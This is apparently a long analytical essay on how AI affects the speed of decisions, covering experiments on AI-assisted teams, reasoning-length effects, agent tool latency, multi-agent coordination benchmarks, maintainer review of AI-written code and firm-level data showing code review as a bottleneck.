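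AI can also make some coordination unnecessary. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams of two without it, and spent about 16% less time than individuals without it. If one person can do a pair's work, the pair doesn't have to schedule a meeting. But someone else may still have to approve the idea, and the experiment didn't follow the proposals through the company.

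*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap. In one arrangement, pairs talked through a task and an AI system then wrote a draft from the transcript. These pairs were much less likely to produce a document, and their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale. The comparison has several weaknesses, including differences in session timing, uneven dropout, and marking that was sensitive to length. In the same experiment, presenting AI as a partner to think with was associated with gains among the best documents.

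### When a team can't keep up with its tools

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, by two researchers at Microsoft, describes a session in which three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, from the first idea to the finished text, using whichever AI tools they liked. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

The observers logged 33 uses of AI. Teams accepted the output once, modified it five times and never rejected it. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27 uses, but team members may have checked some of those outputs privately, and a busy observer may have missed other checks.

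The participants' own accounts are more informative. All three teams complained that they couldn't absorb the material fast enough, and two admitted they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". After about half an hour, one team stopped using AI to design its experiment because it would have had no chance to recover from a mistake in the design. Another stopped asking the AI to challenge the team's ideas and switched to simpler instructions.

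Working separately caused part of the difficulty. Each researcher could have a long conversation with an AI system without teammates seeing it, and someone then had to combine the results. One AI-written summary used so many unexplained abbreviations that teammates struggled to understand it. On another team, some members waited while others chose a dataset. Afterwards, every team wanted to do the stages one after another. Working in parallel shortens a decision only if combining the results takes less time than the parallel work saved.

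The researchers also gave the problem to an automated system, which wrote a complete draft in the time remaining without human help. Nobody graded that draft or the teams' papers, so the session doesn't show which approach produced better research.

Twelve people in one session can show that this kind of overload happens, but not how common it is. No team worked without AI or with more time, so the deadline alone might explain much of the trouble. Having to copy text between programs may also have made the tools harder to use together than necessary. A fairer test of decision speed would give some teams a shared record of their AI work and measure how long each team took to reach a result that all its members were willing to defend.

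### From scored tasks to strategic choices

A chess player can find out after the game whether a move was good. Sunde and colleagues' program has an estimated rating above 3,600, compared with 2,839 for the top human at the time, so it can evaluate even a world champion's moves. Over thousands of games, professionals also learn which positions deserve more thought. A company that chooses between two markets sees the result of only the one it chose, often years later and hard to separate from luck. Its managers therefore have much less opportunity to learn when another week of analysis would be worthwhile.

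The tasks also start with the problem already defined. The urn players knew that the mix would change, and a chess player knows whose move it is. In a company, people may spend months deciding whether there is a problem, or whether it is theirs to solve. AI might speed up that part considerably, for example by detecting a fall in orders earlier, but none of these experiments would measure that gain.

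Even in chess, the recorded time doesn't include all of a player's thinking. Players also think during their opponents' turns, as Vidulich and Tsang point out, so a reply that looks instant may have taken ten minutes' work. Organisations can also work on a decision during a notice period or before a scheduled meeting.

The evidence on the return to extra thought carries over most directly. In the 30-day decision, deliberation took six days. If its returns faded as they did for the grandmasters, with *a* = 0.2, and each day of delay did the same harm, managers who could think ten times faster would do best to deliberate for 4.1 days. The whole decision would take 28.1 days, a pass-through of 0.03. That is less than the 0.09 from Amdahl's formula because the managers would use most of their extra speed to make a better choice. A board that has only skimmed the documents could gain much more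 from another hour of reading than a grandmaster gains from another minute on a move, so its *a* could be quite different.

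## Tests of AI systems: longer reasoning, faster output and teams of agents

Researchers can set how long an AI system reasons, run it on faster chips or start several copies of it, whereas they can't make a person think ten times faster. The system's logs also record how long each step took. Most of these tests use agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

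### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

The earlier curves for a single decision-maker rest on the assumption that extra thought never makes an answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which it does make answers worse. In the simplest, a model must say how many fruits there are, given an apple and an orange. The correct answer is always two, but the prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities.

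Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% right when it reasoned at length. For DeepSeek R1, the researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When the questions included five distracting statements, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the answers got longer.

In these results, returns to thinking are negative from the start, which fits neither the exponential curve nor the long-tailed one. The best stopping time is therefore zero, and a faster model that used its extra speed to reason longer would do worse.

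Part of the decline may be a selection effect like the one in chess. The steep drop disappeared when the researchers set R1's reasoning budget themselves, which suggests that when the model gets confused, it tends to both reason for longer and answer wrongly. Similarly, several models solved more logic puzzles when told to reason for longer, but when models chose their own length, their longer answers were less accurate. Opus 4's trouble with the fruit is harder to explain this way, because it appeared both when the researchers set the reasoning budget and when the model chose its own length.

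Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failure, and found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as reasoning got longer. All nine models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so current models may not make the same mistakes.

Reasoning can shorten a job. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma needed 18 rounds of tool use per task with reasoning and 109 without. Without reasoning, it got stuck retrying failed file edits, and 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed. Here reasoning saved more work than it added, like planning in Horvitz and Breese's model. This was the most extreme case, and the gap for Qwen was much smaller.

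### What faster output does to an agent's total time

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next instruction. Faster output shortens only the model's part of the loop.

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The average request took 4.3 minutes and involved about nine calls to the model and eleven to tools. The model accounted for 41% of the time and tools for 60%, with a slight overlap. By Amdahl's formula, an infinitely fast model would make the average request only 1.7 times faster.

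Models could write much faster than they do. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a 2025 demonstration at 1,500 tokens per second (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) and argues that hardware is still far from its physical limits. The Claude models in the developers' logs typically produced 47 tokens per second. Raising that to 1,500, a 32-fold speed-up, would cut the average request from 4.3 minutes to about 2.6, a pass-through of 0.15.

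Even that assumes the model's whole share speeds up. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex took about 3.1 seconds to produce its first token at each step. A typical step then produced 184 tokens, which took another 3 seconds. Generating tokens faster without shortening the wait for the first one would therefore save at most half of the model's time per step.

Requests also differ widely around the average. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time was only 0.3 seconds, so a faster model would speed up many short requests almost in proportion to its speed. But tool calls longer than a minute made up 85% of tool time, though they were only 4% of all calls.

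Other measurements give very different shares. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed ten applications and found that tools and other components outside the language model dominated the time in five. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed software tasks including start-up, *SPORK* (2026) timed web research, and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) timed agents answering questions from stored documents. The last three columns show the results of applying Amdahl's formula to their figures.

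| Task | Source | Model's share of time | Ceiling on speed-up | Speed-up if the model is 10 times faster | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Chang and colleagues | at most 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Operating a desktop computer | Chang and colleagues | under 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Questions about stored documents | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | at most 38% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
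| Daily coding requests | Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Software tasks, with start-up | *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 | 1.6–1.7 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Web research | *SPORK* | 63% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| General assistant tasks | Yuan and colleagues | 71% | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| Data analysis | Yuan and colleagues | 96–98% | 25–50 | 7.4–8.5 | 0.87–0.93 |

The model's share of the time varies partly because the tasks differ. *JS²* (2026) found that the model took 60% of the time in one set of web searches and 99.9% in short coding exercises, where running the finished code takes almost no time. The share also depends on the equipment. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can seem to be limited by either the model or the tools, depending on which is slow.

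Checking takes much of the remaining time. In *AgentCgroup*, running tests took 73% of the time the agent spent on commands with one model and 45% with the other. But some of the waiting is avoidable. In one commercial search service, Chang and colleagues found that repeated queries made up two-thirds of all searches and storing the results saved 19% of total search time.

Agents also queue for the model. According to *JS²*, waiting for a free slot replaces writing as the main delay when many requests arrive at once. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing two processors from 15 to 25, each agent's writing speed fell from 30 tokens per second to 10. If all the agents were writing at the same time, their combined output also fell. The processors had run out of memory for the agents' earlier work and had to keep reprocessing it.

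In the developers' logs, the agent spent 92% of total session time waiting for its user, and the model was working for only 3%, so an infinitely fast model would have shortened the sessions by about 3%. The 92% figure exaggerates the delay, since people leave sessions open overnight. If every break longer than an hour is counted as one hour, people account for 64% of the time and the model for 14.5%, so an infinitely fast model would make sessions at most 1.17 times as fast. Users presumably spent some of the waiting time reading and checking the agent's work, but the logs don't distinguish this from time away from the computer.

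*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that while a user considers an agent's question, the agent could work out its response to each likely answer. The user would then get a reply at once, but the agent would also have computed several replies that nobody needs.

### Work that more copies cannot shorten

More copies of a model can help only if the work can be divided among them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several solvers can share an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in separately, but extra solvers don't help with a hard one, where each number depends on the ones before it.

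Suppose a task has 100 steps of one minute each. If the steps are independent, 100 agents finish in a minute, plus the time to combine their results. If each step needs the result of the one before, 100 agents take 100 minutes, the same as one agent. A single agent that works ten times faster finishes in ten minutes whether or not the steps are independent.

Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with a reasonable number of gates (a polynomial in the input size *N*) and a depth that grows only as a power of log *N*. Depth is the number of steps in which gates must act one after another. They call all other problems inherently serial. Choosing the best of 1,024 reports is parallel, which is why Radner's managers could do it in so few steps. Predicting the paths of many colliding balls is probably serial, because each collision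 changes the next.

The hypothesis is that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and planning a series of actions, are serial, meaning that progress on them requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computing. It rests on a widely held but unproved belief that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial. The hypothesis describes the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues accept that most cases in practice may split well into parallel parts, or that a parallel method may approximate the answer well enough. A manager who needs a rough forecast by Friday may therefore not face this limit.

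Most real work is only partly divisible. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which agents plan and run experiments, using four processors instead of one made each experiment 2.18 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, about 72% of the time was divisible, so no number of processors would have made the experiments more than 3.6 times faster. The other 28% or so was mainly the agents' reasoning and the movement of data.

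### Do teams of agents finish sooner?

Teams also have to communicate. *Avalon-M1* (2026) models this by supposing that each link to another agent takes up a fixed fraction *c* of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, each of *n* agents has 1 − *c*(*n* − 1) of its time left for the task. In a reporting tree, the average is 1 − 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With *c* = 5%, the formulas give the following amounts of useful work, measured in full-time agents:

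| Agents | Everyone talks to everyone | Reporting tree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 18.1 |

The lead at the top of the tree spends more of its time on messages than the average agent does. With 19 agents reporting directly to it, that share is 95%. *Avalon-M1* adds that if coordination delays a team by at least as long as one agent would need to do the divisible work, no team of any size finishes before an agent working alone.

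Real teams of agents seem to avoid the worst case. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that after an initial burst of messages, each agent kept in touch with about two to five others, and that messaging leveled off between team sizes of eight and sixteen. But when eight agents each took one step of an eight-step calculation, every run failed because they never agreed on how to round a number passed between two of them, though they discussed it each time.

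Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, organised in four different ways, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Both had the same total number of reasoning rounds.

| Task | Change in success rate against one agent |
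|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software fixes | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order. A team of agents had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could see both at once.

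On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They also tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is a strict test because the budgets were equal, so each team member got less reasoning than an agent working alone. Firms that use teams will usually pay for more computing. Kim and colleagues measured success, not elapsed time, so their results can't be used to calculate a pass-through.

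*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose work overlapped. Two agents had to add different features to the same program, working in separate workspaces but able to exchange messages. Across 652 tasks, pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

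Some of that fall is to be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent's part had succeeded independently at the same rate as in two-agent teams, teams of three would have succeeded 57% of the time and teams of four 47%. The actual results were clearly worse, so agents in larger teams also seem to have interfered with each other's work.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Two agents might agree on which lines each would change but never discuss the values that both pieces of code had to use. Of the pairs whose first message included a plan, 29% produced clashing edits, compared with 52% of the other pairs.

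Working faster can make this kind of coordination harder. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes systems that warn an agent when a teammate has changed something it depends on. Agents work in seconds, so the warned agent has often written the conflicting code before the warning arrives. The paper proposes scheduling the work beforehand so that fewer warnings are needed.

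Good planning can make a team both faster and more accurate. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) tested a system called Co-Coder, which keeps closely connected parts of a program with the same agent. It finished in 442 seconds and passed 68% of the tests, compared with 800 seconds and 57% for agents working in sequence. Giving each agent its own files took 806 seconds, because the agents wrote parts that didn't fit together and had to redo them. Claude Code's agent teams, which divided the work themselves, took 536 seconds but had the lowest pass rate, 54%.

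Someone must still decide which edits to combine. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, give the example of a shop's program that must apply a discount once. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module and another adds it to the checkout. Each of these edits alone improves the program by two points, and a third agent's repair to the receipt adds one. Combining all three improves the program by only one point, because customers now get the discount twice, while combining only the pricing edit and the receipt repair improves it by three.

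Li and colleagues prove that if the parts of a program fall into *k* groups with no conflicts inside any group, choosing the group with the largest gain keeps at least 1/*k* of the total improvement. Here *k* is two and the separate gains add up to five points, so the guaranteed minimum is 2.5 points, and the better group gains slightly more than that. The method works only if somebody knows which parts interact and has a reliable test of each edit.

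Teams using newer models beat single agents on some long tasks, but they take longer. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rebuilding 200 programs that they could run but whose code they couldn't see. A lead agent using GPT-5.6 Sol could hand work to other agents, and typically started four or five. The teams produced better programs than one agent, at three to seven times the cost. They took about 3.5 times as long when the lead waited for the other agents, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it kept working.

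In the quickest arrangement, the lead agent kept working while its workers did. When given few instructions, it often acted on partial results or finished before the workers had reported, which lowered quality by about six points. Telling it to collect every report first removed the loss but made the team slower.

The workers helped most with planning. When they only explored the program and the lead wrote and checked the code, the team did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Beyond four workers, extra coders and checkers added little, while extra planners kept improving the results. In another test, where the agents received an outline of the program, Samway and colleagues found that coding was the better stage to delegate. In both tests, delegation helped most at the stage that limited performance.

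### From passing the tests to being accepted

In nearly all of these results, code counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In March 2026 METR reported how often such code would satisfy maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. It had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes that addressed real problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

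The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Full review is therefore inconsistent as well as slow. Even after METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and the AI models' overall scores were 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic grader.

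Some rejections concerned style or a project's own conventions. In others, the change passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. A test suite checks only what its writers thought to test. The gap should be much smaller where an automatic check covers everything that matters, as in a machine-checked proof.

A gap this size could use up much of the time AI saves. If half the proposals in the earlier queue example came back after each review, the reviewer would have 14 reviews to do each week but time for only ten.

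METR doesn't regard its result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks. METR suggests a future study that would measure how long AI agents and people take to finish a change, including review and revision.

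## Field data from software firms: faster coding and slower review

Software developers leave a timestamp on almost everything they do. A developer writes code on her own copy of a program and saves it in small bundles called commits. When a change is ready, she opens a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review it. They comment, ask for revisions, and eventually approve or reject the change. The team then merges approved changes into the shared program and periodically packages the current version as a release. Approving a pull request is a decision in the sense used by Mintzberg's group, because other developers start building on the change once it is merged. Platforms such as GitHub record when each request was opened and approved, so researchers can time thousands of these decisions without asking anyone how long they took.

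METR's trials timed programmers on single tasks. Company records can also cover the later stages, when a colleague has to approve the work and it goes to the customer.

### How much of the gain reaches a release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, partly through Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool. They studied autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work on a task independently and submit a finished pull request.

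Developers tend to try a new tool when they have a lot of work, which would make any tool look effective. Some who appear not to use AI may also be using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Agents the developer watches | Agents working alone | All three |
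|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by about 180% in total, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If commits stand for the speed of coding, the pass-through is:

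log(1.3) / log(2.8) = 0.25

The pass-through is 0.29 if the calculation starts from pull requests instead, and 0.09 if it starts from lines of code, though lines are a poor measure because AI tools write wordier code than people do. The release total also excludes agents working alone, which can't publish releases themselves. Excluding them from both sides of the calculation gives a pass-through of 0.30.

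This pass-through measures throughput, so it is only analogous to the one for decision time. Each change may still take longer to release. Releases have probably also grown. With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, each release would contain about twice as many commits as before, so counting releases may understate how much new work reached users.

The gain in commits looks solid. Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI, and found no lasting gain from a GitHub Pro subscription and a gain of about 23% from Docker, a packaging tool that may well save time itself. The gain in releases is less certain. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so the calculation excludes them. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but the rise was close to zero, with wide margins of error, among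 those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent. All these figures come from tools that developers adopted in 2022 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and in Google's store for browser extensions. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

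### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. Flour and yeast have a low elasticity in baking, because extra flour can't replace missing yeast. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, so a surplus of code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and combine it.

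For a small example, take a team in which code and human effort start out equally important, so that 1% more of either one adds about half a per cent to output. If code grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, their model gives:

Growth in output = (½ × *A*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

| Elasticity | Twice as much code | Ten times as much | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
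| 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 1 | +41% | +216% | no limit |
| 2 | +46% | +333% | no limit |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's formula, with code's weight of one half in place of the share of time spent thinking. At 0.25 the ceiling is much lower, and a team that has doubled its code has already had most of the gain it will ever get. (That the elasticity and the pass-through both come to 0.25 is a coincidence.)

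Real software passes through several such steps, and under the model a tool's effect depends on where in the process it is used. Autocomplete speeds up only the typing, so its gain shrinks at each later step. An agent that opens pull requests skips some of those steps. A modest improvement late in the process could therefore increase releases more than a huge improvement in coding.

The data fit this pattern fairly well. Measured in logarithms, 89% of the growth in commits carries over to pull requests, which agents can open themselves, but only 44% of the growth in pull requests carries over to projects. Some of that second drop may have nothing to do with a shortage of reviewers, because a developer who gets more done may do it on the same projects.

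The formula also keeps human effort at each stage fixed, which Demirer and colleagues admit is a big simplification. Developers at many firms have used the time they saved on coding for reviewing.

### Slower approval at 655 firms

Before a firm can use a new AI tool, it has to compare products, get security and legal approval, and run a pilot. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, probably for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used those differences to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments.

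Their August version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but finished work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a gain of more than 12%. In November they updated the paper with data up to August 2026, from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the new estimates for agents:

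| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (finished tasks on the firm's list) | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time spent waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
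| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Throughput rose and latency got worse, as expected from the queue for one reviewer. The new estimate for finished work exceeds the 12% that the August version had ruled out. The set of firms also changed, so the two versions are hard to compare exactly, but five more months of data made a noticeable difference.

Developers produced 35.7% more pull requests while spending 22.7% less labour on coding, so each hour of coding yielded about 1.76 times as many requests. Relative to that speed-up, the pass-through to finished work is log(1.137) / log(1.76), or 0.23. This is close to the figure from GitHub, although the data and the measure of output are different.

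The effect on decision time depends on how long a change originally took to write. The next table assumes that writing became 1.76 times faster and approval took 56.1% longer, whatever the size of the change.

| Writing before (hours) | Approval before (hours) | Total before | Total after | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 34.1 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 21.3 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 0.19 |

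A change now gets through sooner only if writing it used to take at least 1.3 times as long as getting it approved. Small fixes that used to spend most of their time waiting for approval now take longer overall. These estimates apply averages to hypothetical cases, and a firm with a separate, faster approval process for small fixes would get different results.

A shortage of review hours can't fully explain the modest rise in finished work. With 36% more code and 43% more review labour, output should have risen by between 36% and 43% if both were as effective as before, whatever the elasticity, but it rose by about 14%. Corrections probably account for some of the gap, since Chen and Stratton found in August that a larger share of changes needed revision once firms had adopted agents. Some of the extra requests may also have contained little that mattered, or stalled at a later stage.

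Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Reviewers at these firms wrote more comments and took longer, and bug reports didn't rise. Woodruff sees the slow review as a safeguard working under a heavy load. However, the labour figures suggest that the increase in care was smaller than the increase in time. Labour rose by 43.4% and requests by 35.7%, so labour per request rose by only about 6%. Much of the added time was probably waiting, including waiting between rounds of comments.

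Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Newcomers need time to learn a system before they can judge changes to it well. Woodruff also points out that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor proxy for the number of outages. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began to require a senior person's approval for such changes. Sah and Stiglitz would expect this extra check when the quality of proposals falls.

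Chen and Stratton also use their model to project output to 2031. If review stays at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Output in the second case should grow roughly in line with coding, so the slow-review case has a throughput pass-through of about log(1.578) / log(4.414), or 0.31. Five years is a long time to extend estimates that moved this much between August and November, but the gap between the two cases is so large that speeding up review would raise output far more than most further gains in coding.

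### One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

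The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order had little effect at first. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because more productive developers choose to use AI heavily.

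It is uncertain how much of the doubling came from AI, because developers were not randomly assigned to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models or AI review may have caused it, but so may something unrelated to AI, so they put AI's total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

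The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the gain doesn't seem to come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces, which a public target can encourage. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase in output seems to have been real, as far as code volume can show.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were at work, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing:

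| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the code, but no less of it in total. Taking the 3.1-fold growth into account, they commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is a little more per reviewer, while about nine times as many went through without any human review. Most of the reviewers' extra work was approving requests without comment, which the typical reviewer did about twice as often. Some of these approvals may have been the ritual that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, and others may have been sensible decisions on changes that needed no comment, but the records don't show which were which.

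Individual decisions didn't get faster. The time from first commit to merging rose across the company, and the queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They went through no more rounds of revision than the others, so rework doesn't seem to explain the delay. The changes may have taken longer because they were harder to understand for reasons other than their size.

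The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was added to a project, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix there than to open a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence about slow damage, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were now reading less of the code. The data did not cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

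### Reading harder or handing over

At the 655 firms, people still did most of the reviewing, even though 79.1% had AI review tools. At the company with the target, within months AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were.

The difference is probably due mainly to how much review requests increased. A reviewer who gets 36% more requests can take time from coding and keep reading, but a team with three times as many can't keep that up. The same firms might therefore read harder at first and hand over later, and Chen and Stratton's average could include firms that had already done so. Incentives differed too. The company judged its engineers on the number of pull requests merged, which slow, critical reviews reduce. Because the company didn't cap spending on AI tools, He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

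Reviewers who read more carefully keep the old standard but take longer to approve each change. Handing over the review can cut the wait for a routine change to minutes, but that time covers a different kind of check. Timing changes against a fixed acceptance standard, as Wang proposes, would separate these two effects. Neither study had such a standard, so neither shows how much faster the company could have approved changes of a known quality.

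### How well AI reviews code

Automated review was already useful with older models. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covered 1,568 pull requests with an AI review, from three projects at one company. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, but most noticed only a minor improvement in the code.

Opinions of newer tools are better. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said that AI did not reduce the time they spent on reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents said they reviewed faster with AI, and that 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviewing, against 4% who thought it had made it worse. Yet using AI for review did not eliminate the difficulty of keeping up with the volume, since the backlog can grow even when each review takes less time. The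 tools may have improved between the two surveys, but both rely on the kind of self-report that proved wrong among METR's programmers.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck, 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written, and only 14% said it had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI review and so benefits if review looks like a problem. The self-review figure is still a concern for the industry, because an agent reviewing its own code will probably miss the same problems it missed when writing it.

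CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to decide which ideas were worth building before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that writing code costs so little, people skip that step and the reviewer has to decide, often after the change is finished. If Gill is right, some of the added review time is spent on a decision that product managers used to make, and firms could shorten the review queue by turning down more ideas at the start.

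Code review may not be the last obstacle. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from the software company CircleCI on 28 million automated runs. Developers were very active on their own branches, but the rate at which changes reached the main program was flat or falling. The article attributes this to several later steps, including design review, compliance and release procedures. Firms that automate code review might therefore find that changes pile up at a later step.

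None of this data measures how many serious faults AI reviewers miss that people would have caught, or how many they catch that people would have missed. Those numbers matter most to a firm that wants to hand review over to AI. Asking developers whether a comment was useful can't provide them, because nobody comments on a fault that everybody missed.

### Does every layer of review make work ten times slower?

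Some programmers say that "every layer of review makes you 10x slower". If this were literally true, a change that takes an hour to write would need ten hours with one layer of review, 100 with two, and 1,000, or about half a working year, with three.

Coding got faster and approval got slower at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, so the delay can't be a fixed multiple of the time spent writing. If delays did multiply like this, a developer who wrote the change in six minutes instead of an hour would get it through three layers in 100 hours instead of 1,000, a pass-through of one.

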